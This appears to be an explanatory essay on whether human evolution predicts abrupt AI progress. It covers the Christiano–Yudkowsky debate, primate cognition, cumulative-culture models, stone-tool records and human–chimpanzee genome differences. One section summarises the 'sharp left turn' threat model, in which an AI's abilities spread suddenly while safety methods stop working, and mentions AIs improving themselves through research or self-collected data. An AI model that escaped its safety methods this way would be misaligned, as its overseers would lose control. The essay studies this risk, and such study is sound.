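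Ngo then proposed a cleaner test, a thought experiment in which people breed monkeys for thousands of generations, always choosing those that seem to be making the most progress towards a technological civilisation, until the monkeys build one. Christiano's argument implies that the monkeys' progress would be much smoother than ours was, but Ngo leaned slightly towards thinking it wouldn't be. He chose monkeys rather than chimpanzees because chimpanzees might already be so close to us in other respects that a sudden jump would be unavoidable.

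### Could AI developers make the same mistake?

Ngo's doubts about the second claim came partly from the history of AI. After *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, described the limits of simple neural networks, much of the field dismissed neural networks, which later proved enormously productive. Ngo also suspected that people who had never seen cultural learning would not have predicted that it could greatly help chimpanzees.

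Such an oversight could matter more in AI than elsewhere because computing power keeps growing while researchers look in the wrong place. If new ideas mostly save computing power, growth in computing should smooth out progress, but if an idea multiplies what computing power can do, finding it late produces a bigger jump than finding it early. Ngo guessed that AI had been moving from the first situation towards the second.

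Developers may also want general ability but be unable to train for it. They may instead train on tasks that are easy to measure and hope that the resulting skills carry over to other tasks, which is how Ngo described GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. In that case the training selects for something other than general ability, much as evolution did.

Shah thought this confused searching badly with searching for something else. He gave the example of a physics student who takes up abstract algebra late and learns it quickly, because he has already learned much of what he needs by studying physics. His algebra improves abruptly, but it would be odd to blame an oversight in how he studied, since he had been trying to learn physics. Shah argued that even developers as clumsy as evolution would make gradual progress if they kept judging their systems by usefulness.

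Ngo answered that the two descriptions are roughly equivalent, because culture is eventually very good for fitness. He quoted Christiano, who had used both descriptions. Selection can't favor a trait because it will help an animal's distant descendants, and it acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing on knowledge that benefits the whole group.

Shah's distinction is still useful, because measuring usefulness directly removes one cause of sudden jumps. Ngo's worry about easy measurements is the better objection, because a developer who can only score short, tidy tasks isn't selecting for usefulness in general.

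One reader calculated from Ngo's numbers that the argument had only a 15% chance of succeeding if both of Christiano's claims had to hold. Ngo changed his overall view by much less than that, explaining that after so many layers of argument he was no longer confident they were discussing the right questions.

### Yudkowsky's reply

In a September 2021 commentary on Christiano's essay, Yudkowsky agreed that selection had never favoured usefulness in chimpanzees, but pointed out that it had never favoured nuclear engineering in humans either. Selection gave our ancestors brains for chipping stone, carrying water and outwitting each other, and the same brains could also build reactors. In his view, this showed that a modest addition to an ape's brain could open up many new fields at once.

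This is a good reply to the simplest version of Christiano's argument. More selection for toolmaking explains why hominins became better toolmakers, but not why they also became capable of algebra, unless the skills that selection did favour carry over very widely. Christiano can accept that they do, and say that earlier apes would have gained the same broad ability if selection had favoured those skills sooner. But this relies on a guess about how smoothly that ability would have developed.

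Yudkowsky's main complaint was that Christiano's argument depended entirely on this guess. He thought Christiano had assumed that progress is normally smooth, found a reason to set aside the one apparent exception, and returned to the assumption. He asked which chimpanzees had got 10% of the way to the Moon, and which earlier company had 95% of the ideas behind Amazon and a tenth of its value.

Christiano had defended his approach with a point about probability. Suppose that minds do normally improve smoothly, but that there was a 30% chance that evolution's target would shift in a way that produced an abrupt rise anyway. Then the abrupt rise can't be very strong evidence against smoothness, because

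P(abrupt rise | jumpy) / P(abrupt rise | smooth) ≤ 1 / 0.3 ≈ 3.3

Someone who started at even odds should move to at most 77% in favour of jumps. If the chance that evolution's target had changed was only 5%, the likelihood ratio could be as high as 20, and they could reach 95%. Yudkowsky replied that theories which explain away the few awkward facts often don't deserve a high prior probability. The formula is correct, so this part of the dispute depends on how plausible the change of target was before anyone considered the human case.

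He also conceded that progress should look at least somewhat different when people aim at generality. He thought it "very plausibly true" that the first AI with truly general ability would be less sophisticated than a chimpanzee's brain. But he saw no reason to conclude that years of large economic effects would come between that system and a far more powerful one.

### Cheetahs and their designers

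When the two men discussed evolution again that November, Yudkowsky asked Christiano to imagine an investor who wants faster cheetahs and, unlike natural selection, can copy good ideas from other species. Until very recently, this investor would have envied falcons and ignored humans, who are slow runners. Humans eventually built cars that could outrun cheetahs, but by then they already dominated the planet. If general intelligence has to accumulate for a long time before it beats specialised methods, AI developers might likewise invest in specialised systems and neglect the line of research that matters most.

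Christiano thought Yudkowsky had picked the wrong milestone. An AI that is no use as a factory robot may still help people design better robots, and he expected it to attract huge investment for that reason. He expected AI systems to be mediocre at research before they were excellent at it, and even mediocre help with research is very valuable. Human evolution has no counterpart to this stage, because early hominins could not do any of what natural selection did.

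This answer is convincing about investment, but accepting it means giving up part of the analogy. If helping with research is what matters, the speed of human evolution is little evidence either way.

They also disagreed about how early a better brain becomes useful. Christiano believed human brains are better than other animals' at nearly everything, including moving a body around. He thought a human brain adapted to an elephant's body would beat an ordinary elephant in a fight without tools. Yudkowsky found this strange and wondered whether their whole disagreement depended on it. If Christiano is right, extra intelligence is useful long before it produces weapons or cars, and selection should have been favoring it in many animals.

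That is in tension with his 2018 argument. The more broadly useful a better brain is, the harder it is to maintain that there was little selection pressure for one before hominins. He could reply that a better brain is useful but takes a lot of resources, or that selection favoured control of the body rather than invention.

### What selection favoured in primate brains

Biologists have tested several explanations for primates' large brains, mostly by comparing living species. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar argued that the main pressure was social. Primates that live in larger groups tend to have a larger neocortex (the brain's outer layer) relative to the rest of the brain, perhaps because they have more allies and rivals to keep track of. The ecological explanation is that the pressure came from finding food. In 2017, Alex DeCasien and colleagues compared more than 140 primate species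 and found that diet predicted brain size, while group size did not, after allowing for body size and shared ancestry. Fruit-eaters had about 25% more brain tissue than leaf-eaters of the same body weight. Fruit is scattered and ripens at different times, so finding it may take more memory and planning.

Christiano's argument is compatible with either account, since keeping track of rivals and finding figs are both fairly different from designing machines. Evidence that primates evolved a more general kind of intelligence is harder to reconcile with his argument.

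In 2011 Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland gathered published reports on 62 primate species. They counted how often researchers had seen each species invent a new behaviour, learn from others, use tools, extract hidden food or deceive a companion, and adjusted the counts because scientists study some species much more than others. Species that scored high on one measure tended to score high on the others. Those with high overall scores also tended to have larger brains and to do better in laboratory learning tests. The team inferred that high general intelligence had evolved separately at least four times, in capuchins, baboons, macaques and great apes.

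Experiments give this view some support. Evan MacLean and colleagues (2014) gave 567 animals from 36 species, including primates, birds and rodents, two tests of self-control. In one, the animal had to go round to the open end of a transparent tube instead of grabbing straight at the food inside. Species with larger brains in absolute terms did better. Among the primates, species with more varied diets also did better, but those living in larger groups did not.

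These results make it hard to believe that selection did almost nothing to improve general problem-solving before hominins, but they don't show that selection favoured general ability as such. Abilities might be correlated across species because they use the same parts of the brain, or because the same species needed several of them at once. Field reports also depend on what observers notice and think worth publishing.

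A much older experiment shows that selection can produce a large gain on one task without much gain in general ability. Starting in the 1920s, the psychologist Robert Tryon bred two groups of rats, one from those that made few errors in a maze and the other from those that made many. Within about seven generations, the two groups' scores hardly overlapped. But when L. V. Searle gave their descendants a range of other tests in 1949, the "maze-bright" rats were not better overall, and the "maze-dull" rats did as well or better on some tests. A few generations of breeding for one task is a poor model of millions of years in the wild, where animals face many different problems.

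Christiano's premise is more plausible for culture than for problem-solving. Selection seems to have been improving primates' general problem-solving for a long time, at least as a by-product. There is less evidence that it favoured accurate imitation, teaching and language, which let knowledge build up from one generation to the next. If these abilities were what changed in hominins, the 2% in the example above could be a fair guess for them but much too low for reasoning.

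### What minds in between should look like

The two views lead to different predictions about Ngo's monkeys. If Christiano is right, the breeder should see a long series of animals, each somewhat better than the last at making tools and learning from each other, and animals halfway through the series should have something like halfway technology. Shah agreed, at least if the breeder could reward early signs of intelligence and culture. A breeder who rewarded only working cities would see no differences to select for a very long time. On Yudkowsky's view, even a breeder who rewarded early signs should see only modest improvements in ordinary monkey skills until the last few necessary parts were in place, and then a wide range of new abilities within a short time.

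Christiano's view implies that there will be a substantial period in which AI systems are useful but unremarkable researchers. In 2021 he expected that once AI output was comparable to human output, its impact would take about a year to double, not weeks, and that later doublings would be faster. He reasoned that if AI-driven research improves smoothly, it should overtake human research when the two are about equally fast. If it were much faster by then, it would have overtaken human research earlier.

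Yudkowsky agreed that mediocre self-improvers would come before great ones, but thought the gap might be a month or even an hour. He said humans had gone from being mediocre at improving their own mental tools to building AI in about 10,000 years. That is less than 0.2% of the time since the split from chimpanzees.

Christiano and Yudkowsky can both account for the intermediate minds that existed. *Homo erectus*, whose brain was between a chimpanzee's and ours in size, made stone handaxes well beyond anything chimpanzees make, which is the sort of halfway technology Christiano would expect. But hominins went on making broadly similar handaxes for more than a million years and had nothing like our effect on the planet, which fits Yudkowsky's view. To choose between these readings, we would need to know how strongly selection favoured better toolmakers at the time. If the pressure was strong,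 a million years of similar handaxes suggests that halfway minds are poor at technology. If it was weak, *Homo erectus* may have been under no more pressure than chimpanzees to make better tools.

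## The view that shared knowledge, not individual intelligence, made the difference

Handaxes may also have stayed similar for a million years because toolmakers learned roughly what their elders knew and added little that lasted. The economist Robin Hanson explains the whole gap between humans and chimpanzees in a similar way. In *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), his summary of a live rematch of the 2008 debate, he argues that our ancestors' key advantage was building up insights through culture. Chimpanzees also have culture, but he thinks they don't have enough of it. Language made human culture more precise and easier to share, and free hands and wider ranges gave humans more use for it.

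Hanson says that culture brings only minor benefits until it has enough support, so humans could pull far ahead of other apes without any great change in brain design. He adds that one species got all the gains because chimpanzees could not copy humans, whereas societies that came late to farming and industry could copy the pioneers and still benefit greatly. In 2008 he had asked what would stop an AI's innovations from spreading to its rivals, as innovations spread among people.

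Joseph Henrich, who studies human evolution at Harvard, made a much fuller case in his 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success*. One of his examples is bitter manioc, a root that contains enough cyanide to poison people slowly. Indigenous communities in the Amazon make it safe by scraping, grating and washing it, then leaving the pulp for two days before baking it. Boiling removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness, so someone experimenting alone would see no reason for the extra work, and might not fall ill for years. People who trust the recipe do better than people who reason their way to a shorter one. Henrich also describes European explorers who starved in places where local foragers lived well, because their intelligence could not make up for their lack of local knowledge.

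### How slightly better copying can start growth

The copying figures that Ngo cited show how long a single skill lasts, but the number of skills a group has also depends on how fast it gains new ones.

Suppose a group knows *K* skills, and each skill has a chance *f* of surviving into the next generation. The group invents one skill from scratch per generation. Each existing skill also leads to *b* new ones on average, because people improve and combine what they know. The next generation's stock is then

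K′ = (f + b)K + 1

If *f* + *b* is less than 1, the stock grows until losses balance gains, at 1/(1 − f − b). If *f* + *b* is 1 or more, the stock never stops growing. The table shows how a group's stock grows from zero when *b* = 0.04.

| Chance that a skill survives a generation | Skills after 100 generations | After 400 generations | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 17 | 17 | Levels off at 17 |
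| 95% | 63 | 98 | Levels off at 100 |
| 96% | 100 | 400 | Gains one skill per generation |
| 97% | 170 | about 5,250 | Doubles about every 70 generations |

Going from 90% to 95% makes the final stock of skills six times larger, and two more percentage points remove the ceiling. Nobody alive at the time would notice the difference between 95% and 97%, because after ten generations, or about 250 years, the first group has 9.6 skills and the second has 10.5. This fits Hanson's observation that whatever first set humans apart made the population they could support grow faster, but did not make it larger straight away.

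Cleverer inventors could also have made the stock start growing, even if no one had become better at copying. If fidelity stays at 95% and *b* rises from 0.04 to 0.06, the stock grows exactly as fast as in the bottom row.

Larger populations could also have made the difference, since more people make more discoveries and a learner has more experts to copy. In 2004 Henrich used a model based on this idea to explain why Tasmanians stopped making bone tools and some other equipment after rising seas cut them off from mainland Australia. Other researchers dispute both the archaeology and the idea that population size explains the loss.

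No real stock of skills grows like this forever, because learners have limited time and easy improvements run out. The model is most useful for the early stages, when a group is close to the threshold.

### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

If culture accounts for most of the difference between humans and apes, then young children, who have not yet absorbed much of it, should reason about as well as apes and be better mainly at learning from others. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested this by giving 16 tasks to 105 children aged about two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The physical tasks included keeping track of hidden food, comparing quantities and choosing a tool, and the social tasks included copying a solution and following someone's gaze.

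Children and chimpanzees both succeeded on about 68% of trials in the physical tasks. In the social tasks, children succeeded on about 74% and chimpanzees on about 36%. One of the social tasks was to get food out of a tube after watching someone else do it. *Higher social skills are distinctly human, toddler and ape study reveals* (2007) reports that apes bit the tube or tried to break it open, while the children copied the experimenter. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special skills for taking part in culture, rather than simply having more general intelligence.

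The subjects' ages make the result hard to interpret. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, according to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, so many were nearly grown, while the toddlers' brains still had years of development ahead. Equal scores at those ages don't show that adult humans and adult chimpanzees reason equally well about physical things. Testing older children wouldn't settle the question, because they would have had years of conversation and teaching. The experimenters were also human, which may have helped the children in the social tasks.

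These tests could also easily miss a difference in reasoning between a chimpanzee and a child, because they hardly distinguish a baboon from a chimpanzee. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave them to 18 macaques and baboons. The monkeys' results were largely comparable to those of apes, even though their brains are much smaller. Ravens later performed much like great apes on tests of this kind too.

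### Whether chimpanzees can copy what they cannot invent

For knowledge to build up, learners have to acquire things they would not have worked out for themselves. Some researchers doubt that apes ever do this. In their view, an ape that sees others feeding at a termite mound learns that the mound is worth investigating, then works out the technique alone. They call the techniques an animal could work out this way its "zone of latent solutions". Captive chimpanzees do reinvent many of the techniques wild ones use.

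van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, tested the idea at a sanctuary in Zambia. They gave two groups, 66 chimpanzees in all, a box that released peanuts. To work it, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer against a spring, hold it open while putting the ball in, and push it shut. About 75 balls lay around each box. In three months no chimpanzee solved it, although many tried, and in each group they once broke the lid off and helped themselves. The team left the boxes in place for eight more months, with only occasional checks, and never found a ball inside.

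The team then trained one female from each group, in eight sessions of about 20 minutes, and let the others watch her. Over the next two months, 14 more chimpanzees learned to work the box. The order in which they learned matched who had watched successful attempts and how often. One female, Rachel, succeeded after seeing it done nine times, while another, Renate, was close by for 406 successful attempts and never managed it.

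This is good evidence that chimpanzees can learn from others what they fail to invent. It doesn't establish that they copied the sequence of actions, and van Leeuwen and colleagues leave open whether the chimpanzees learned something simpler, such as which objects mattered. They may also be unable to learn harder skills from others. *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make and use sharp stone tools* reports on another experiment, in which people tried six ways of teaching four animals from the same sanctuary.

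So chimpanzees probably have some capacity for cultural learning. This fits the threshold explanation, in which they have that capacity but lose skills too easily, or improve them too rarely, for knowledge to build up. The box experiment can't show how far below the threshold they are, because it covered only one skill, passed on once, and no chimpanzee improved on the trained females' method. Also, a group can retain a skill even if most of its members never learn it.

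### Stone tools over 3.3 million years

Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, tried to determine when our ancestors came to depend on inherited knowledge. They counted the steps needed to make each kind of stone tool. They compared these counts with those for tools made by nonhuman primates, tools made by people who had never worked stone, and the products of random flaking. None of these requires cumulative culture, and they took between one and six steps.

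ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) reports that hominin tools stayed within that range from 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago. Over the next 1.2 million years, making a tool took four to seven steps, and from about 600,000 years ago it took five to 18. Scientific American's *Humans Started Passing Down Knowledge to Future Generations 600,000 Years Ago* reports that Neanderthals made tools in nine to 13 steps, so cumulative culture may be older than the split between their line and ours.

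Better teaching may have been part of the change. Toolmakers of this period began gluing stone points to wooden handles. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* cites experiments suggesting that many such techniques are very hard to learn just by watching.

The date when cumulative culture began is quite uncertain. In his dissertation, *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions*, Paige (2022) compared 1,197 collections of tools with primate tools and random flaking, and concluded that hominins relied on cumulative culture by about two million years ago. He found that the best-supported dates for a speed-up fell within the last million years, but warned that dating errors and the larger number of recent sites could affect them. The 2024 comparison also included tools made by inexperienced people, which may be one reason for its later date. Ropes, nets and wooden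 structures could be older than either date and have left no trace. It is safest to treat 600,000 years ago as the latest likely start of cumulative culture.

Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, found no gap in the early African record long enough to suggest that hominins had forgotten how to make stone tools. Faithful copying could explain this continuity, but each generation might equally have reinvented the skill, because untrained people can work out early flaking methods for themselves.

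People with modern brains but no training made stone tools about as simple as those of other primates, as Henrich would predict. But random flaking produced tools in the same range, so the number of steps needed to make such simple tools is weak evidence of their maker's intelligence.

### Why culture may need better minds

Yudkowsky's reply to this whole line of argument is that knowledge builds up only in minds that can understand it. He suggests that even if a machine could transfer skills directly between chimpanzees' brains, they would probably still not understand linear algebra in a million years.

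If brains and culture each need the other, there may be no fixed answer to how much each contributed. Here are some invented scores for what an individual can do:

| | Without inherited knowledge | With human knowledge available |
|---|---|---|
| Ape brain | 1 | 2 |
| Human brain | 3 | 1,000 |

The points credited to the human brain and to culture depend on which is added first. Adding the brain first gives the brain 2 points and culture 997, while adding culture first gives culture 1 point and the brain 998. Both calculations are correct. Henrich's explorers roughly illustrate the lower left-hand box, although they had plenty of European knowledge.

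Chimpanzees raised by people give some evidence of how much an ape's brain can learn from human culture. In the late 1940s the psychologists Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee called Viki in their home, much like a child. After years of training she could say about four words. Later chimpanzees learned more than a hundred hand signs, but none has learned language as fully as a young child does. To explain why chimpanzees can't do simple jobs in human society, Hanson points out that people have domesticated very few species, and that most animals refuse orders even when they understand them. This doesn't explain why a chimpanzee raised among people who talk all day learns so little.

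The difference between Viki and a child must lie in their brains, but it could be a difference in social learning rather than reasoning, as Herrmann and colleagues would expect. The two aren't clearly separate, though. The survey of 62 primate species in the previous section found that species whose members learn more from each other also tend to invent more. *Reading wild minds* tested seven primate species in simple competitive games against people, and found that skill at guessing what an opponent would do correlated with brain volume but not with the size of the species' social groups.

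Culture may also cause greater individual intelligence to evolve. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean ones. The Sumatrans were better at solving problems, although all the animals lived in zoos under similar conditions. Forss and colleagues suggest that animals with more chances to learn from others gain more from intelligence, so selection also improves their ability to learn alone. The two species could differ for many other reasons. But if the same thing happened in hominins, culture caused some of the growth in individual intelligence.

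Experiments could still separate copying from invention. Researchers could pass the same set of skills along a chain of chimpanzees and a chain of young children, then record how much each learner loses (*f* in the model) and how many improvements each one adds (*b*). Neither experiment described above measures both. If chimpanzees and children differed mainly in how much they lost, that would favour Hanson's explanation, while a large difference in improvements would favour Yudkowsky's.

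The order of events is weaker evidence. *Homo erectus* already had an enlarged brain a million years ago, 400,000 years before stone tools became clearly too complex to make without cumulative culture. If that order is right, something other than complex toolmaking traditions made the brain's early growth advantageous. Much of what separates foragers from astronauts, however, appeared in the last 10,000 years, with little sign of a matching change in human brains. Culture is therefore a much more plausible explanation for the difference between foragers and astronauts than for the difference between apes and foragers.

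### Whether a gain like this can happen twice

Yudkowsky examined the consequences of this view in 2013 because it could undermine his conclusion about AI. If our ancestors gained most of their advantage by becoming able to accumulate knowledge, and that change happens only once, then an even better brain might not bring a comparable advantage.

He answers that humans may have only just crossed the threshold and could be 1% of the way past it, with most of the benefit still to come. People pass on knowledge slowly, through speech and writing, and every student has to start from the beginning. AIs might copy complete skills from one to another, or make thousands of duplicates of their best scientist.

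He then raises an objection to his own answer, which is that going from no accumulation of knowledge to 1% might multiply a civilisation's abilities far more than going from 1% to 99%. A thousand individuals who share a little could outdo a hundred million who share nothing, while a thousand who share perfectly might still lose to a hundred million who share a little. He replies that if that first step had already brought most of the gains, it is hard to see why the printing press and the industrial revolution that followed appear to have brought larger gains than speech or writing did.

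In the simple model above, both sides are partly right. The stock of knowledge changes from stagnant to growing only once. But if a skill's chance of surviving rises from 97% to 100%, growth rises from 1% per generation to 4%, and the stock doubles about every 18 generations instead of every 70. Better copying can't speed growth beyond that, because survival can't exceed 100%. Any further acceleration has to come from more people, more inventive people or shorter generations. An AI that copied itself perfectly would still need good ideas, but it could pass them on without waiting the 25 years of a human generation.

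Yudkowsky also considers the idea that humans crossed a threshold of generality. Humans can grasp ideas that chimpanzees can't represent at all, such as the number thirty-seven, and perhaps a mind that can grasp such ideas can in principle think about anything. He finds this less convincing than the argument about communication, since many people try to learn linear algebra and fail. Given unlimited time, someone could simulate a genius by following instructions with pencil and paper and still not understand any of the genius's thoughts.

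He is willing to believe that hominins crossed real thresholds, but he very much doubts that we have already passed all the big ones. He also admits that growth records alone can hardly confirm or refute claims about one-time gains. His position is therefore a reasonable expectation about minds in general, but the human case itself gives it little support.

### What Pope concludes about AI

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, uses the cultural explanation to argue that human evolution provides no evidence about how suddenly AI will improve. He is arguing against the prediction of a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly spread to many fields at once while the methods for keeping it safe stop working. People who expect this often cite our ancestors, whose abilities grew rapidly after millions of years of slow genetic change.

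Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, attributes the takeoff to culture. Nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies. If a brain makes two small adjustments per second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution adjusts the genes once. Even if culture preserved only one ten-thousandth of what each generation learned, Pope calculates, it would advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. Brains could therefore have improved smoothly all along, with little visible effect until people began to pass on what they learned.

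The calculation treats one adjustment in a brain as equal to a generation of natural selection, which is a very loose comparison. It also implies too much if we overlook the word "preserved". By the same arithmetic, culture would match evolution's pace if only about one part in a billion of each generation's learning lasted. Chimpanzees very likely pass on more than that to their young, yet their technology hasn't advanced rapidly. Rapid progress depends on whether new knowledge arrives faster than old knowledge disappears, which Pope's figures don't show.

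Pope argues that AI developers can't make a comparable gain by keeping learning that is now thrown away. They use most of their computing power to train one large model, rather than training billions of small ones and deleting them. They do train each new model from scratch, but with so much more computing power than the last that reusing the earlier training would add relatively little. He still thinks a fast takeoff is possible, either because AIs start to do AI research or because they collect for themselves the data they need to become more capable. He expects both to be less abrupt than the human case and easier to study in advance.

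In *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* (2023), Jan Kulveit, another AI researcher, disputed the biology. Animals have many ways to pass on information without genes, including imitation, chemical signals and structures such as beaver dams. Because passing on information is so useful, he finds it odd that evolution would have left an enormous gain untouched until humans. He suspects that the important event was the start of cultural evolution, a second search process in which ideas spread, compete and improve. Once each idea was copied more than once on average, that process could lead to discoveries such as fire and trade.

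Kulveit imagines a 128-bit spell that gives 50% more offspring to anyone who repeats it exactly. Apes might have gone millions of years without finding it, despite having more than enough capacity to learn it. Its discovery would then cause a sudden, large change that no one could have predicted from the apes' brains or their copying. Nobody knows whether early culture depended on a discovery like that, so Kulveit thinks we can't use the human case to predict a sudden jump or to rule one out.

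Kulveit also doubts that AI has escaped the waste Pope describes. A person could explain something new to GPT-4, the leading model at the time, but it would remember none of it in a new conversation. This example concerns what a model learns in use, whereas Pope was writing about training, where developers do preserve what the system learns. If many copies of an AI could pool everything they learned in use, they would overcome a limit much like the one Pope thinks held our ancestors back. The benefit would depend on how much they learned that training had not already taught them.

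## How much genetic information separates humans from chimpanzees

In his 2011 rematch with Hanson, Yudkowsky argued that the design of the human brain must be compact because the genome that builds it is small. In the 2012 post *Neuroscience basics for LessWrongians*, Chris Hallquist quotes and criticises this argument. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each one of four chemical bases. Specifying a base takes two bits, so the whole sequence fits in 750 megabytes. Yudkowsky said that at least 90% of this was junk and that only about 30,000 genes were there to build the whole body, including the brain. He concluded that the brain was not very complicated compared with Windows Vista. On this argument, the changes since the split from chimpanzees must take even less information to specify.

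"Junk" here means DNA whose sequence makes no difference to the organism. Biologists usually find the DNA that does matter by comparing species. It changes more slowly than the rest because selection removes harmful mutations from it. In 2014 Chris Rands and colleagues estimated that selection preserves 8.2% of the human genome, and in 2023 the Zoonomia project, which compared 240 mammals, estimated at least 10.7%. That leaves 60 to 80 megabytes for the body and brain together, close to what Yudkowsky assumed.

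This method can miss DNA that matters. Commenters on Hallquist's post discussed a stretch of DNA that zebrafish need to develop normally. The human version works in its place, although the two sequences have little in common. Other DNA may matter only as a spacer between two genes or switches, but spacers add almost no information because only their length matters. Specifying a length of 1,000 letters takes about 10 bits, while specifying 1,000 particular letters takes 2,000.

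### What "98 or 99 percent the same" counts

The familiar figures cover only the DNA that software can match between the two genomes. The Chimpanzee Sequencing and Analysis Consortium matched about 2.4 billion letters in *Initial sequence of the chimpanzee genome and comparison with the human genome* (2005). The 1.23% single-letter difference it found includes positions that vary among people or among chimpanzees, so it put the fixed difference between the species at 1.06% or less. It gave a total of 35 million single-letter changes. (1.23% of 2.4 billion is only about 30 million, so the total seems to allow for DNA that the software could not match.)

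The consortium also counted about 5 million insertions and deletions. These are much rarer than single-letter changes, but one insertion can add thousands of letters. Varki and Altheide, in *Comparing the human and chimpanzee genomes*, estimate that insertions and deletions involve about 90 million letters and bring the total difference to about 4%. The American genome institute said in its press release, *New Genome Comparison Finds Chimps, Humans Very Similar at the DNA Level* (2005), that the species share 96% of their sequence. The 99% figure, which leaves out insertions and deletions, is also a fair summary of the same data.

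The early drafts handled repetitive DNA badly because short fragments of it look too alike to put in order easily. *A high-quality bonobo genome refines the analysis of hominid evolution* reports that the first bonobo genome had more than 108,000 gaps and lacked the vast majority of its large duplicated segments. Yoo and colleagues used much longer fragments and could read most ape chromosomes from end to end. With the repetitive regions included, between 12.5% and 27.3% of an ape genome either failed to align or had no simple one-to-one match. The highest figures come from comparisons with gorillas.

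Two people's genomes also fail to match in many places, so subtracting these figures from 100 does not give a proper measure of genetic similarity. The supplement by Yoo and colleagues compares a reference human genome with a second person's and a chimpanzee's, leaving out the sex chromosomes.

| Share of the reference human genome | Second person | Chimpanzee |
|---|---|---|
| Aligns at all | 95.1% | 91.1% |
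| Aligns one-to-one | 89.0% | 85.0% |
| Letters that differ where the genomes align one-to-one | About 0.2% | About 1.3% |

So about 15% of the human genome has no simple match in the chimpanzee's, but 11% has none in another person's either. Much of the mismatch lies in the middles and ends of chromosomes, where long repeats grow and shrink quickly. Some of it reflects failures of the software. The single-letter difference, meanwhile, has hardly moved since 2005. (One sentence in the supplement puts it at 0.15–0.16%, no more than the same passage gives for two human genomes. That is probably a misplaced decimal point.)

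None of these percentages measures description length. If a mutation copied a 10,000-letter stretch from one chromosome to another, the percentage counts 10,000 new letters, but describing the change takes only the location and length of the original and the location of the copy.

### How many bytes the differences take

The most generous estimate counts every single-letter change. If the two lineages accumulated changes at the same rate, half of the 35 million, or 17.5 million, occurred in the human lineage. A list of these changes must give the position and new letter of each. The changes are 171 letters apart on average, so recording the distance from the previous change takes fewer bits than recording the full position. Each distance takes about 8.9 bits, and specifying which of three possible new letters appears takes another 1.6. The whole list comes to about 183 million bits, or 23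 megabytes.

Insertions and deletions would add up to about 18 megabytes if every inserted letter had to be written out. The true figure is lower because much of the inserted DNA is copied from elsewhere in the genome.

Most of these 23 megabytes have nothing to do with being human. The consortium found that most differences between the species' proteins are neutral or slightly harmful changes that spread by chance. Many of the genetic differences are also older than the split, because the ancestral apes already differed from one another and the two lineages inherited different variants. The consortium's assumptions imply that between an eighth and a quarter of the differences are that old. Yoo and colleagues estimate a much larger ancestral population, with an effective size of 198,000, which would raise that share to about 60%.

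A second estimate counts only changes in functional DNA. Science News' *Chimps to People* reported that as many as 3 million of the differences lie in protein-coding and other functional areas. Listing half of them, 1.5 million, would take about 2 megabytes. But even in functional DNA, many changes have no effect, and those that do can spread by chance. Nobody knows how many improved anything, so the table uses three guesses, along with the assumption that 8% of the genome is functional.

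| Share of the 1.5 million changes that were useful | Number of changes | Space needed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,500,000 | 2 megabytes |
| 10% | 150,000 | 260 kilobytes |
| 1% | 15,000 | 32 kilobytes |

The space shrinks a little more slowly than the number of changes, because each change takes more bits to locate when the changes are further apart. All three rows cover the whole body, so they include changes to feet, skin, digestion and disease resistance as well as to the brain.

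Changes to proteins account for little of the total. The consortium found that 29% of proteins are identical in the two species and that the typical protein differs by two amino acids (the units that make up a protein), with one change in each lineage. Humans have around 20,000 protein-coding genes, which suggests about 20,000 amino acid changes in the human lineage. Most of the other changes in functional DNA affect when, where and how strongly genes are active.

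### How much selection could have written

Another way to estimate the useful part is to ask how much natural selection could have achieved in 6.5 million years, which is 260,000 generations at 25 years each.

The biologist J. B. S. Haldane worked on this problem in 1957. A variant spreads because individuals without it die or fail to breed more often, and a population can afford only so many such losses. Suppose a variant has an advantage *s* and a share *p* of the population carries it. Each generation, selection removes about s(1 − p) of the population and raises *p* by about sp(1 − p). Raising *p* by a small amount therefore costs 1/*p* times that amount in deaths. Adding this up from the starting share p₀ until everyone carries the variant gives

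total cost = ln(1/p₀)

measured in multiples of the population's size. The advantage *s* has cancelled out. Weak selection causes fewer deaths per generation but takes more generations, so the total is the same. A variant that starts in one individual in 10,000 costs about nine times the population, spread over the whole period.

*The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) notes that Motoo Kimura, another founder of mathematical genetics, pointed out that this cost is exactly the information gained by fixing the variant. In bits, that is log₂(1/p₀), or about 13 for the variant in the example.

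Haldane estimated that replacing one genetic variant with another typically requires total deaths from selection equal to 30 times the population size, partly because a variant spreads less efficiently when its effect is hidden in individuals who carry only one copy. He also guessed that a species could lose about 10% of its members per generation to this selection. These estimates allow one substitution every 300 generations, or about 870 on the human line. Specifying a position in the genome and its new letter takes about 33 bits, so 870 changes fit in less than 4 kilobytes.

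A more generous limit, which Yudkowsky used in a 2007 essay, is one bit per generation. If half of all offspring die without breeding, and selection alone determines which half, each generation adds as much information as the answer to one yes-or-no question. That gives 260,000 bits, or about 32 kilobytes. In Kimura's units, Haldane's 10% is about 0.14 bits per generation, so the two limits differ mainly in how many deaths they attribute to selection.

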